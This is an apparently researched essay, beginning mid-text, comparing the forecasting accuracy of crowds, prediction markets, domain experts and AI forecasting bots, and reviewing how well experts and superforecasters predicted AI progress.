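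That method combined prediction-poll forecasts from ordinary forecasters and superforecasters, using weighting and extremizing, while the analysts' forecasts were market prices. Arb's review points out that the project's own prediction market, whose traders had no secret information, did about as well as the analysts' market. A plain average of the project's forecasts did notably worse, so much of the 34.7% difference probably came from the formula for combining forecasts. Goldstein's team had also picked the best of many formulas after seeing the results, though they said that several others came within 2% of it. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler accept that nobody has compared superforecasters with analysts on the same kind of platform.

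The classified market wasn't a clean test of expertise either. Analysts chose their own questions, so a specialist on the Horn of Africa might have forecast the price of the ruble.

Analysts spend most of their time writing reports, which rarely state numerical probabilities. A report might express "moderate confidence" that a country will be at greater risk of violence. In *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports*, Stastny and Lehner (2018) posted 99 forecasts from 41 such reports as questions on the classified market. Five experienced analysts who hadn't written the reports then read them and estimated the probabilities the reports implied. These estimates were off by 0.416 on average, compared with 0.302 for the market.

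The traders often had newer information, since the market opened at least 13 days after a report came out. This probably explains only a small part of the gap in accuracy. When the readers adjusted their estimates for later news, their error fell only to 0.394, and the market's lead was smallest on the questions with the longest delays.

Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell*, reanalyzed the data and found a bigger problem. The readers had also given their own forecasts before and after reading each report.

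| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Classified market | 0.188 |
| Readers' own forecasts before reading | 0.194 |
| Probabilities inferred from the reports | 0.252 |
| The same, adjusted for later news | 0.238 |
| Readers' own forecasts after reading | 0.150 |

Before opening a report, the readers were about as accurate as the whole market, although each was forecasting alone. Their own forecasts also influenced the probabilities they inferred from the reports, with a correlation of 0.52, and the readers who forecast best inferred the most accurate probabilities. On 22 of the 83 questions with at least two readers, the inferred probabilities differed by 50 percentage points or more. The reports' score of 0.252 may therefore reflect how hard it is to turn vague prose into a number more than what the reports' writers believed.

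The average score of 0.150 in the last row looks like an error. Mandel reports a standard deviation of 0.355, almost the largest possible for scores between 0 and 1 with that average. That would require nearly every forecast to be 0% or 100%. Stastny and Lehner found that reading a report improved the reader's forecast 113 times and worsened it 91 times, a difference that could be due to chance.

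Neither the market nor the reports did well on these questions. Only about 18 of the 99 events happened, so a forecast of 18% for every event would have scored about 0.15. Nobody knew that rate in advance, but both methods gave these events probabilities that were far too high. Four of the 15 events that the market put at 60% to 80% occurred.

The reports contained useful information even when their conclusions were wrong. In 37 cases a reader moved their own forecast away from what the report implied, and 32 of those changes made the forecast more accurate. Stastny and Lehner suggest using crowds to estimate what will happen and written analysis to explain why.

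The agencies made little use of the market. One official estimated that only 10 to 20 finished reports cited it during its lifetime. When Samotin and colleagues interviewed 25 national security professionals, 60% named bureaucratic politics as an obstacle, 56% a lack of interest in probabilities and 48% ignorance of how accurate the forecasts were. Friedman and Zeckhauser note in *Why Assessing Estimative Accuracy is Feasible and Desirable* that the agencies don't systematically score their own estimates. Mandel proposes a fairer trial in which analysts working in their usual way answer the same questions as the market, and some of them give numerical estimates from the start.

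### Inflation, unemployment and interest rates

Economists publish numerical forecasts, and the outcomes are published every month, so the comparison with crowds is much cleaner. *Kalshi and the Rise of Macro Markets* (Diercks, Katz and Wright, 2026) compares Kalshi's prices since 2022 with the Bloomberg consensus, a survey of professional forecasters taken shortly before each release. For the Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions, it compares them with futures contracts, which are traded mostly by institutions. Kalshi lists contracts on a range of outcomes, so its prices imply a probability distribution with a mean and a median.

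| Average error on the day, in percentage points | Professional benchmark | Kalshi mean | Kalshi median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headline inflation | 0.081 | 0.069 | 0.063 |
| Core inflation (without food and energy) | 0.070 | 0.070 | 0.080 |
| Unemployment rate | 0.109 | 0.117 | 0.107 |
| Federal Reserve interest rate | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.000 |

Kalshi's clearest lead over the economists is on headline inflation, and it is small. It is 0.018 percentage points a month, which adds up to about six tenths of a point over three years of monthly figures. The statistical evidence is also thin. Three of the 18 comparisons that Diercks and colleagues made with the Bloomberg consensus were significant at the 10% level, and chance alone would produce about two.

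Kalshi's perfect record on interest rates depends on one meeting, in September 2024, when traders were split between a quarter-point and a half-point cut. Kalshi's prices implied that the larger cut was more likely, and the Federal Reserve chose it. At longer range, up to 150 days before a meeting, Kalshi's errors were similar to those of the New York Fed's survey of market professionals.

These results don't show that amateurs match economists. The Bloomberg consensus is itself a crowd forecast, drawn from a pool of about 1,600 forecasters, with around 80 estimates for the most popular figures, according to *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (2026). Kalshi has professional market makers. Its traders can also look up the consensus before a release, so its final price may partly repeat the economists' forecast.

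Kalshi's more distinctive advantage is speed, since its prices change within minutes while the New York Fed's survey comes out about every six weeks. Before the July 2025 meeting, the implied chance of a rate cut rose to 25% after remarks by two Federal Reserve governors, then fell when a jobs report was stronger than expected.

Economists' judgment seems to help most when the economy is changing in ways that past data don't cover. *LGB+* (2026) compares the Survey of Professional Forecasters, a quarterly US survey of economists, with statistical and machine-learning models. The survey did well both before and after the pandemic, except on inflation. *Deep-π* (2026) finds that the economists' forecasts were much further off than a neural-network model's while inflation was rising in 2021 and 2022, but they forecast its fall better. *The Shape of Macroeconomic Beliefs* (2026) reports that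 forecasts by Kalshi's traders beat simple rules, such as repeating last month's figure, clearly on headline inflation but only modestly on core inflation.

Superforecasters did better than Polymarket in the comparison on central bank decisions, which covered 25 meetings. When each meeting counts equally, instead of each day, the superforecasters score 0.102 and Polymarket 0.126, where lower is better. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the result, and one of its own data scientists did the analysis to rebut a boast by Polymarket's chief executive. The result supports choosing forecasters by their record, but it doesn't show whether a panel of monetary economists would have done better.

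### Influenza and measles

Crowds have done worst against specialists when forecasting infectious disease. Dudley and Magdaleno studied 16 Polymarket markets on weekly US flu hospitalizations between January and May 2026. Each market divided the possible hospitalization rates into ranges. They compared the prices with forecasts from FluSight, a Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) project that combines weekly predictions from many research teams.

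The market averaged 0.154 on the 0 to 2 version of the Brier score, which put it in roughly the bottom fifth of the individual FluSight models. The combined FluSight forecast beat the market on every measure.

To test whether the market could still improve the FluSight forecast, Dudley and Magdaleno mixed the two as

q = α × FluSight + (1 − α) × market

and searched for the α that gave the best score. For both the Brier score and the logarithmic score it was 1, meaning that any weight on the market made the forecast worse. A third measure, which gives credit for being close to the right range, put 18% of the weight on the market, but the improvement was tiny.

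Measles has no equivalent of FluSight, so the market was compared with ARIMA, a standard statistical method, which predicted future case counts from past counts alone. Traders could see the same past counts, but ARIMA scored better in every month from January to April 2026, and its logarithmic score was about 34% better on average. The test covered only four months, and because no epidemiologist took part, it shows a weakness of the market more than a strength of experts.

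Traders also gave some probability to impossible outcomes. The flu contracts covered hospitalizations since the start of the season, a total that can't fall, yet traders in the first market put 7.8% of the probability on ranges below the current total. That share soon fell to about 1% but never reached zero. Anyone who noticed could have sold those contracts for a nearly certain profit, but only $15,000 to $25,000 was traded each week, so there was little to gain.

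Dudley and Magdaleno think their method favored the market, because they averaged its scores over its whole life, including late prices that reflected newer data. This holds only if the markets didn't open long before the FluSight teams submitted their forecasts, since early prices would then have counted against the traders. Averaging the scores doesn't affect the bets on impossible outcomes.

The FluSight teams had models of how infections spread, fitted to years of surveillance data. They also forecast the same quantity every week, soon learned how far off they had been, and had their forecasts averaged with those of other teams. Medical knowledge alone seems to matter less. In the best study in Arb's review, health professionals and experienced forecasters performed about equally well. In an unpublished extension that compared a crowd of each, the forecasters were about 3% ahead.

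### Which studies will replicate

Scientists have also forecast which published findings will replicate. Organisers of several large replication projects in psychology, economics and other social sciences asked researchers for probabilities in a survey, then let them trade contracts that paid out if a finding replicated. *Predicting replicability* (Gordon and colleagues, 2021) pooled four of these projects, with 103 findings. Market prices correctly predicted the result for 73% of the findings. The correlation with the outcomes was 0.58 for market prices and 0.56 for the average survey answer, so trading improved little on the survey.

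Researchers have useful information here because they know how to spot warning signs such as a small sample or a barely significant result. These four projects had no comparison group of outsiders, but the project on COVID-19 preprints compared people with more and less experience. They judged 100 claims, and the organisers ran new replications of 29. The experienced participants classified 61% of the claims correctly and the beginners 69%, a difference that may well be due to chance.

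### When expertise helps

Weather forecasters are among the best-calibrated professionals studied, which Gardner and Tetlock attribute to making explicit predictions and revising them after quick, clear feedback. Someone who forecasts rain every day gets hundreds of results a year, while a specialist who predicts whether a government will fall within ten years may wait a decade for one. Even weather forecasters lose most of their skill beyond about a week, so feedback can't overcome the inherent difficulty of predicting some events.

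Experts and crowds tend to agree when good data and a public model exist. In June 2026, Scientific American reported that Polymarket gave 2026 a 34% chance of being the hottest year on record and Kalshi gave it 32%. The climate scientist Zeke Hausfather projected 28% from temperature data. No such model existed for the hantavirus outbreak on a cruise ship a month earlier. Polymarket put the chance of the World Health Organization declaring a pandemic at 19%, and later at 5%. An infectious-disease researcher called the chance "very, very low", which was probably sensible but can't be scored because it gives no number.

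Asking experts for numerical forecasts makes it possible to correct them, but it is less clear that it makes them more accurate straight away. Stastny and Lehner list three earlier studies in which experts stated probabilities, with calibration errors of 0.014 to 0.025, compared with 0.097 for the intelligence reports. But when Lehner and colleagues inferred probabilities from a set of unclassified reports in 2012, the error was only 0.018. The 99 questions used to assess the intelligence reports may have been harder.

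Gardner and Tetlock think that extra knowledge of politics and economics stops improving forecasts at about the level of an attentive reader of a good newspaper. A scholar of Egypt in 2010 knew far more than such a reader about the country's grievances, but those had existed for decades. The timing of the 2011 uprising depended on a street vendor's protest in Tunisia and on millions of people guessing what their neighbors would do.

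### How structured panels limit group pressure

When experts meet, the first person to speak or the most senior member can pull everyone else's estimates in the same direction. If ten panelists each have an error with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points and the errors are independent, the error of their average has a standard deviation of about 6 points. If group pressure raises the correlation between their errors to 0.5, that standard deviation rises to about 15 points, and the panel is not much better than one member.

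The Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, collects estimates separately to prevent this. Each expert privately gives a probability and the reasons for it. The organiser sends everyone an anonymous summary, and each expert privately revises their estimate, sometimes over several rounds.

Experts' reasons matter as much as their estimates. Suppose eleven of twelve specialists put the chance that China would seize the Second Thomas Shoal at 10%, and the twelfth says 60%. The average is about 14%. If the twelfth had misread the question as asking about any clash at the reef, a summary of the panel's reasons would expose the mistake and the average would drop to 10%. If the twelfth knew about ships that the others hadn't heard of, the others could raise their estimates. If everyone had seen only the numbers, the twelfth would probably have moved towards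 the majority in both cases, and the panel would have lost the information about the ships.

The COVID-19 preprint project used a version of this method that also let participants discuss each claim between their two estimates. Beginners changed their answers more than experienced participants did. Some of the change may have been learning and some conformity, and conformity would make a panel look more certain without making it more accurate. An organiser who keeps the first-round estimates can check whether the discussion helped by scoring both rounds once the outcomes are known.

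## What changes when the forecasters are AI systems?

An organiser can now assemble a large panel of AI systems quickly and cheaply. Most of these forecasters are bots, programs that search for news, prompt a large language model such as ChatGPT or Claude for a probability, often several times, and combine the answers. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, writes that AI forecasters now equal or beat top human performance. There is fairly good evidence that they equal it, but little yet that they beat it.

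### ForecastBench

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which ranks AI systems against superforecasters. Each round has 500 questions. The institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* explains that a program writes half of them from data series, for example asking whether the Philippines will have more riots in a given month than its recent average. The other half come from prediction platforms such as Polymarket and Metaculus.

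In July 2026 the institute announced its main result in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The top system, from Cassi AI, did not differ significantly from the superforecasters (p = 0.41), and neither did systems from xAI and Google DeepMind (p = 0.14 to 0.16). Cassi's system was also the first to rank above the superforecasters on the questions from prediction platforms. On the data questions, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters in early results, but those questions suit a machine that can look up many figures quickly.

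The superforecasters answered only once, in July 2024, and the AI systems have answered different questions since. To compare them, the institute adjusts for question difficulty. On platform questions, it subtracts the squared error of the market's price on the day the forecast was due from the forecaster's squared error. Dominus (2026) calculates in *The Copier Line* that the superforecasters beat the price by 0.017 on the 57 platform questions that have resolved (0.083 against 0.100), and that Cassi beat it by 0.022 on its own set. The 95% intervals are about 0.002 to 0.035 for the superforecasters and 0.006 to 0.040 for Cassi, so they overlap almost entirely.

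Every human and AI forecaster saw the market's price from ten days before the forecast was due. ForecastBench tested how much the price helps by running its own simple models with and without it. It reports scores on an index where a perfect forecaster scores 100 and one who always answers 50% scores 50.

| Forecaster | Index on platform questions |
|---|---|
| Simple models without the price | 51.5 |
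| Simple models with the price | 68.1 |
| The price they saw, unchanged | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi | 76.6 |

*Figures for August 2026, from Dominus.*

The simple models would have been more accurate if they had copied the market price. Dominus found that 442 of 527 entries were significantly less accurate than the market, and that none was demonstrably more accurate after correcting for the number of tests. This comparison favored the market because it used the price on the due date, which was newer and more accurate than the one forecasters saw. But even against the older price, three-quarters of the entries on the leaderboard were no more accurate.

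The superforecasters saw the market price too, so copying it doesn't explain how Cassi caught up with them. But both started from the work of a mostly human crowd, so the result doesn't show how well either would do on a question that no market covers.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* also objects that some platform questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, are really data questions, while clients usually want forecasts of newer and murkier events. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, but its point about the questions is easy to check and seems right. The institute planned to collect new superforecaster forecasts in autumn 2026, which would solve the problem of the two-year-old human scores.

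### Ten professionals against ten bots

Metaculus runs FutureEval, a tournament series for bots. Ten professional forecasters chosen by Metaculus answer a subset of the bots' questions in the same season, and the bots can't see their forecasts. Metaculus picks a team of the ten best bots based on the other questions, so a bot can't get onto the team through lucky answers to the shared ones. For yes/no questions, each team's forecast is the median of its members' forecasts.

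The two teams' forecasts then get a head-to-head score. On a yes/no question it is

100 × log(b/h)

where b is the probability that the bots gave to what actually happened and h is the probability that the humans gave it. Zero means the teams did equally well. One point is a difference of about 1% in that probability, so if the professionals gave the right answer 70%, a bot team one point behind gave it about 69.3%.

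| Season | Bots' average score | Bots' probability if the professionals gave 70% |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | 62.5% |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | 64.0% |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | 58.6% |
| April–June 2025 | −20.03 | 57.3% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 69.1% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 69.8% |

Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that the professionals' lead of 0.26 points was far from significant (p = 0.935). If the teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 93% of the time. This doesn't prove that they were equal. In the spring, over 99 questions, the 95% interval for the gap ran from 4.87 points behind the professionals to 2.37 points ahead of them. The change from spring to summer could also be due to chance (p = 0.784).

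Much of the improvement since mid-2025 must come from better language models, but the programs around them matter too. Metaculus enters its own simple bots, which use the same prompt with different models. At least one finished in the top ten in every season before spring 2026. Metaculus reports that none did that season.

In the summer, four of the ten professionals still individually beat every bot, down from nine in the spring. The spring results suggest that people and bots have different strengths. The professionals did better on 64% of the questions, but the bots won many of theirs by larger margins. The bots were ahead on numeric questions and behind on yes/no and multiple-choice questions, although the samples were small.

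Bots also compete with the public in the Metaculus Cup, an open contest. De Neufville, who works with the forecasting company Preseen, reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that a Preseen bot came third in the spring 2026 Cup. On 20 August, with the summer Cup still running, bots held five of its top ten places, including first. Metaculus's own simple bots did less well. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that the best of them came 33rd of 1,130 entrants in the spring Cup, and 33rd of the 54 who answered more than three-quarters of the questions.

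A bot has an advantage in a contest that rewards a high total score, because it can research every question. De Neufville describes Preseen's bot reading Amharic election results in PDFs from Ethiopia's election board and checking Vatican newsletters for the Pope's travel plans. Few people would do that much research for one question among dozens.

### A few good bots or all of them

When Wilson combined the forecasts of all 274 bots in the summer tournament, the result scored −12.08 against the professionals, while the top ten bots combined scored −0.26. By the table above, a score of −12.08 is equivalent to giving the right answer a probability of about 62% when the professionals gave it 70%.

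In the spring results, the best bot alone scored −4.51, and teams of two to ten scored about −2. Scores fell with each bot added beyond ten, then levelled off at around 50 bots. Metaculus warns that the differences among the small teams are mostly noise, but the decline in the larger ones is clear.

This resembles what the Good Judgment Project found with people, where a few superforecasters beat hundreds of ordinary volunteers. But the test was a little unfair to large crowds. Metaculus used plain medians, whereas weighting bots by their records could have kept some useful information from the weaker ones. In the spring, 62 of the 173 bots were also Metaculus's own, so the crowd was probably less varied than its size suggests.

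### Do bots make the same mistakes?

Averaging cancels errors only if they differ, and most bots rely on models from a few companies. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for probabilities on 568 resolved Metaculus questions. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77. Spiro gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the usual range for human forecasters.

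By the usual formula for correlated errors, averaging the forecasts of three models whose errors have a correlation of 0.77 cuts the typical error by 8%, and averaging any number of such models cuts it by at most 12%. If the correlation is 0.2, as among people, averaging three forecasts cuts the error by 32%, and averaging those of a very large crowd cuts it by 55%.

Spiro's 0.77 probably overstates the problem, though. Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, so when something happens that everyone thought unlikely, all forecasters have a large error in the same direction. Two forecasters who both knew the true probability of every event would have perfectly correlated errors, even though neither had made a mistake. Better evidence of a shared mistake is that all three models overestimated the chance of events, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. Averaging their forecasts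 can't remove a bias they share. These models were also older, and had only the question and its background.

In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026) tested newer models that had access to research. They work at Mantic, a company that builds forecasting bots. They scored all 101 ways of dividing five forecasts per question among five models, using 113 Metaculus questions. The best mix took two forecasts from a model they had trained specially for forecasting and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4.

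Removing Grok 4 from the mix and choosing the best replacement lowered the score by about 1.7 points, on a scale where always saying 50% earns 0 and perfect foresight earns 100. Removing GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro instead lowered it by less than 0.1. Grok 4 was only the third most accurate model by itself, but its forecasts differed more from those of the others. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro made such similar forecasts that either could replace the other. Aitchison and colleagues chose the best mix on the same questions they used to score it, so the gains are probably somewhat smaller than they look. They treat the ranking of the models as more reliable than the exact numbers.

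The benefit of discussion among AI systems also seems to depend on variety. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) describes an experiment in which deliberation improved the accuracy of groups of different models but not of groups made up of copies of one model.

### Trading with real money

In *Prediction Arena* (2026), Zhang, Liu and colleagues gave six leading models $10,000 each to trade on Kalshi from 12 January to 9 March 2026. Every 15 to 45 minutes, each model received current prices and its positions, could search the web, and decided whether to trade. All six lost between 16.0% and 30.8% of their stake.

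Trading costs explain only part of this. A model that buys at 50 cents when the best bid is 48 is immediately down 2 cents, but the model that made the fewest trades, 129, lost the most. Models whose first trade in a market was more often right did better, while those that did more research did not.

Four weeks into the test, the models also began trading on Polymarket, where they could choose among all the markets instead of a fixed list. They lost 1.1% there on average, compared with 22.6% on Kalshi over the same weeks. Zhang and colleagues can't tell whether the models chose better markets or Polymarket's prices were easier to beat. Caution may explain some of the difference, since one model made no trades on Polymarket and another made 18.

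These losses are consistent with the forecasting results, because a bot can match the market's accuracy without making money from it. Suppose the price is 50 cents, a bot's forecast is 60%, and both are equally accurate, so the best estimate is 55%. If the contract costs 52 cents to buy and fees add 2 cents, the expected profit is 1 cent, not the 6 cents the bot's own forecast implies. If the market is more accurate and the best estimate is 52%, the expected loss is 2 cents.

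*Beyond Forecasting* (2026) therefore treats the decision to trade as a separate problem from forecasting. Its system, which has traded on a live Polymarket account, takes a forecast and then applies rules that can reject the trade and limit the loss from any one decision. The rules have to be set largely in advance, because training a model by trial and error on live markets would cost too much.

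In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander (2026) describes meeting a founder who said his AI had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. Alexander believed him. Even if the story is true, it may be unrepresentative, because founders whose bots lost everything have less reason to talk about it. Della Vedova also found that an automated trader can profit by buying at better prices, without forecasting better than other people. An audited record of several AI traders, including the failures, would be better evidence than any one success.

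### People and bots in the same crowd

A crowd of people and bots should be more accurate than either group alone if the two groups make different mistakes. The spring tournament provides weak evidence that they do, since the professionals won more questions but the bots often won by larger margins. Metaculus could test this by scoring the average of the two teams' forecasts on the questions they both answered.

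Human and AI forecasters are already hard to separate. De Neufville says that top human forecasters use AI to find information and check their analysis. The forecasting survey cites a preregistered study in which an AI assistant made people's forecasts more accurate, even when it was instructed to be overconfident. But if everyone consults the same assistant and shifts their forecasts in the same direction, the crowd's forecast could become less accurate even as individuals improve.

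Spiro looked for this effect in 179 Metaculus questions that were open when ChatGPT launched in November 2022. The crowd's forecasts did move towards what the language models would have said, but no more than would be expected from their moving towards the truth. This is weak evidence against the effect, because the study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it estimated, and its "after" forecasts date from as early as February 2023, when few forecasters can have relied on ChatGPT.

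The effect of bots on market prices is mostly conjecture so far. Bots could help most in thinly traded markets. In Kalshi's 2024 House markets, too few people traded on free public forecasts, but a bot could check hundreds of small markets for pennies each. The harm would come from bots that defer to the market price, because they add no information and won't correct the price if someone pushes it to the wrong level.

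A shared error could also move a price even when stakes are capped. Suppose people with $100,000 between them think an event has a 50% chance, and 1,000 bots with $100 each run on the same model and put it at 60%. If the price is the average of beliefs weighted by money, it will be 55%, though no single account is large. Fleets of this size exist in cryptocurrency trading. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026) describes 3,505 accounts, all running on the same model, that traded real money for 21 days in early 2026.

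Bots may also change who is willing to take part. A person who spends a weekend on research earns nothing if a bot has already found the same facts and moved the price. Informed people might then leave, and the market would lose whatever they know that bots can't find online. Casual bettors might leave too if they lose money faster, which would shrink the profits that pay for everyone's research, including the bots'. But many of them bet for fun and have always lost on average, so they may stay. Prediction polls are less exposed because the organiser can pay people for taking part, as the Good Judgment Project did with gift cards. The organiser can also give extra weight to people whose forecasts differ usefully from the bots'.

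## How well have crowds and experts forecast AI itself?

Most people who made scored forecasts about AI over the past five years expected it to improve more slowly than it did. Superforecasters were usually further off than AI specialists, despite their record on world politics.

Many of these forecasts concern benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test problems that developers use to compare models. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor of machine learning, ran a contest in which professional forecasters predicted scores on two benchmarks: MATH, a set of competition problems, and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from dozens of academic subjects. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) quotes Steinhardt as saying that the real MATH scores fell in "the far right tail of their predicted distributions". Forecasters were too low again in a follow-up contest.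 Reviewers disagree about who did worse. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports that experts underestimated progress even more than the forecasters did, while the 2026 review reports that machine-learning researchers had improved by the second year and superforecasters had not.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

A larger test began in June 2022, when the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 89 superforecasters and 80 experts for four months to forecast threats to humanity from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, and to try to persuade one another. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to the AI outcomes that occurred.

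| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The same advances in language models produced all four outcomes, so they amount to only one or two surprises. If the outcomes had been unrelated, the superforecasters' probabilities would imply about a 1 in 32,000 chance of all four happening, and the experts' about 1 in 500.

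Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate over all 38 questions. The gap between the most and least accurate groups was only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. The experts were more accurate on AI, but their weaker forecasts on climate technology offset part of that advantage. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million.

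The experts expected faster technological progress than the superforecasters did on both AI and climate. Their forecasts were more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. They may have done better on AI partly because specialists tend to expect rapid progress in their own field, which happened to be right in this case.

Individual participants in both groups easily beat a sample of educated members of the public, but they did not beat either of two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. Many questions were about unlikely events or slow-moving quantities, which suit such rules. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that this median beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend rule.

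### Short-run accuracy and long-run risk

The organisers had hoped to use the resolved questions to judge whose views on human extinction and other distant risks deserved more weight. They found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the 38 questions and their estimates of risk by 2100. People who worried a lot about AI were about as accurate on the short-run questions as people who worried little.

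The tournament's scores therefore don't yet give any reason to prefer a high estimate of AI risk over a low one, or the reverse. The superforecasters' errors on benchmarks don't refute their lower risk estimates, because a forecaster could misjudge how fast AI would improve and still be right that it would not cause a catastrophe.

Forecasting skill may still be useful for long-run questions. With 169 people, a correlation has to be about 0.15 to stand out from chance, and a noisy measure of skill makes any real correlation look smaller. Only a few of the 38 questions were about AI, and the participants' scores were close together.

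One of the questions that resolve in 2030 is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The institute started a second project in June 2025, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which puts new questions to the same people about once a month for at least three years. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report on the first three surveys in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*. The 339 experts who completed at least one survey were 76 computer scientists, 76 employees of AI companies, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public answered the same questions.

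Each survey has five or six questions. Some ask for the probability of an event. Others ask about a quantity, such as the score that AI will reach on a benchmark by 2030, and forecasters give three estimates, with a 25%, 50% and 75% chance that the true figure will be lower. The institute supplies past data and states in advance how it will decide the answer. Experts earn $2,000 a year if they complete every survey, and forecasters can win prizes for accuracy or for giving good reasons.

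The institute had about 4,000 experts on its lists, and roughly 7% of them completed a survey. About 28% of those who did had ties to effective altruism, a movement in which concern about AI risk is common, compared with 14% of the people first invited. Only 8% worked at leading AI labs, compared with 18% of those invited. Murphy and colleagues gave some people's answers more weight to correct for these differences, and the results barely changed. But weighting can't correct for traits the institute didn't measure, such as how closely each person follows the newest models.

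The experts disagreed widely with one another. The institute found that about half of the total spread in forecasts came from differences between people and half from each person's own uncertainty. As groups, experts and superforecasters mostly agreed, though superforecasters expected slightly less progress. The public expected the least progress on most questions.

One early result shows that a question's wording can mislead. Experts estimated what share of the panel would choose "rapid" as the best description of AI progress in 2030. Their average answer was 23%, but the paper first reported this as the chance they gave to rapid progress by 2030. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, by titotal, illustrates the difference. Suppose an expert gives rapid progress a 23% chance, and thinks 90% of the panel would say "rapid" if it happened and 20% would say so if it didn't.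 The expert should then estimate the share at 0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2, or about 36%. On the same assumptions, an expert who answered 23% would be giving rapid progress only about a 4% chance.

At least one superforecaster admitted misreading the question, so nobody can tell which version people answered. The institute corrected its wording but defended the question, saying it could check the panel's vote in 2030, while people might still be arguing about whether progress had been rapid.

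### An early proof and a 60% forecast

In August and September 2025 the institute asked the panel for the chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous problems in mathematics that each carry a $1 million prize. The median expert said 60%. A quarter of the experts said more than 81%, and another quarter said less than 30%.

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge guided the search and credits the company's model Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The proof is about 17 million lines of code for the proof checker Lean, and the organisations that maintain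 Lean and its mathematical library endorsed it the next day. In September, OpenAI had announced an AI solution to another of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, on the equations of fluid flow.

We can't tell much from this event alone about whether 60% was a good forecast, because events given a 60% chance should happen more often than not. The forecast's Brier score is 0.16, which is better than the 0.25 for always saying 50%. If a more confident forecaster had said 95%, the event would have been only 1.6 times as likely under that forecast, so someone who had trusted the two forecasters equally would now favor the more confident one by about 61% to 39%.

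The timing is more informative. The survey closed 15 years before the end of 2040, and the proof came 14 months later. If the yearly chance is constant, a 60% chance by the end of 2040 means about 6% a year, or about 7% over 14 months. Even an expert who said 81% would have implied only about 12%. In a news summary of the panel's results, Bazir reports that the experts gave a 20% chance by 2030, which implies about 5% for the first 14 months and will receive a Brier score of 0.64.

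Suppose the more confident forecaster had put the chance of a solution within 14 months at 40%. That is about six times the 7% implied by the median expert, so a solution that early is much stronger evidence for the faster view than the fact that the problem was solved at all. It is still only one event, and across many forecasts, a few events with a 7% chance should happen.

Other forecasters were further off than the panel. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that in a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a problem of this kind was about 2054. Todd, a member of the LEAP panel, had put the chance of it happening by the end of 2027 at 7%.

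The question may also take a while to resolve, depending on its rules. As of late November, the Clay Mathematics Institute, which awards the prizes, had not yet recognised the proof, according to Radar Digital's *Riemann hypothesis proof with Claude is certified in Lean* (2026).

### Forecasts that AI has already passed

The panel's forecasts of benchmarks and company revenue have mostly been too low as well.

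| Measure | Median forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (problems that might take a mathematics PhD student days) | Experts: 75% by 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, hard section (competitive programming) | Experts: 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030 | 33% soon after the survey closed in December 2025 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time | Experts: 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |
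| Yearly rate of revenue at OpenAI and Anthropic combined | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

*The FrontierMath result and the revenue figures are from Todd, and the rest are from the institute.*

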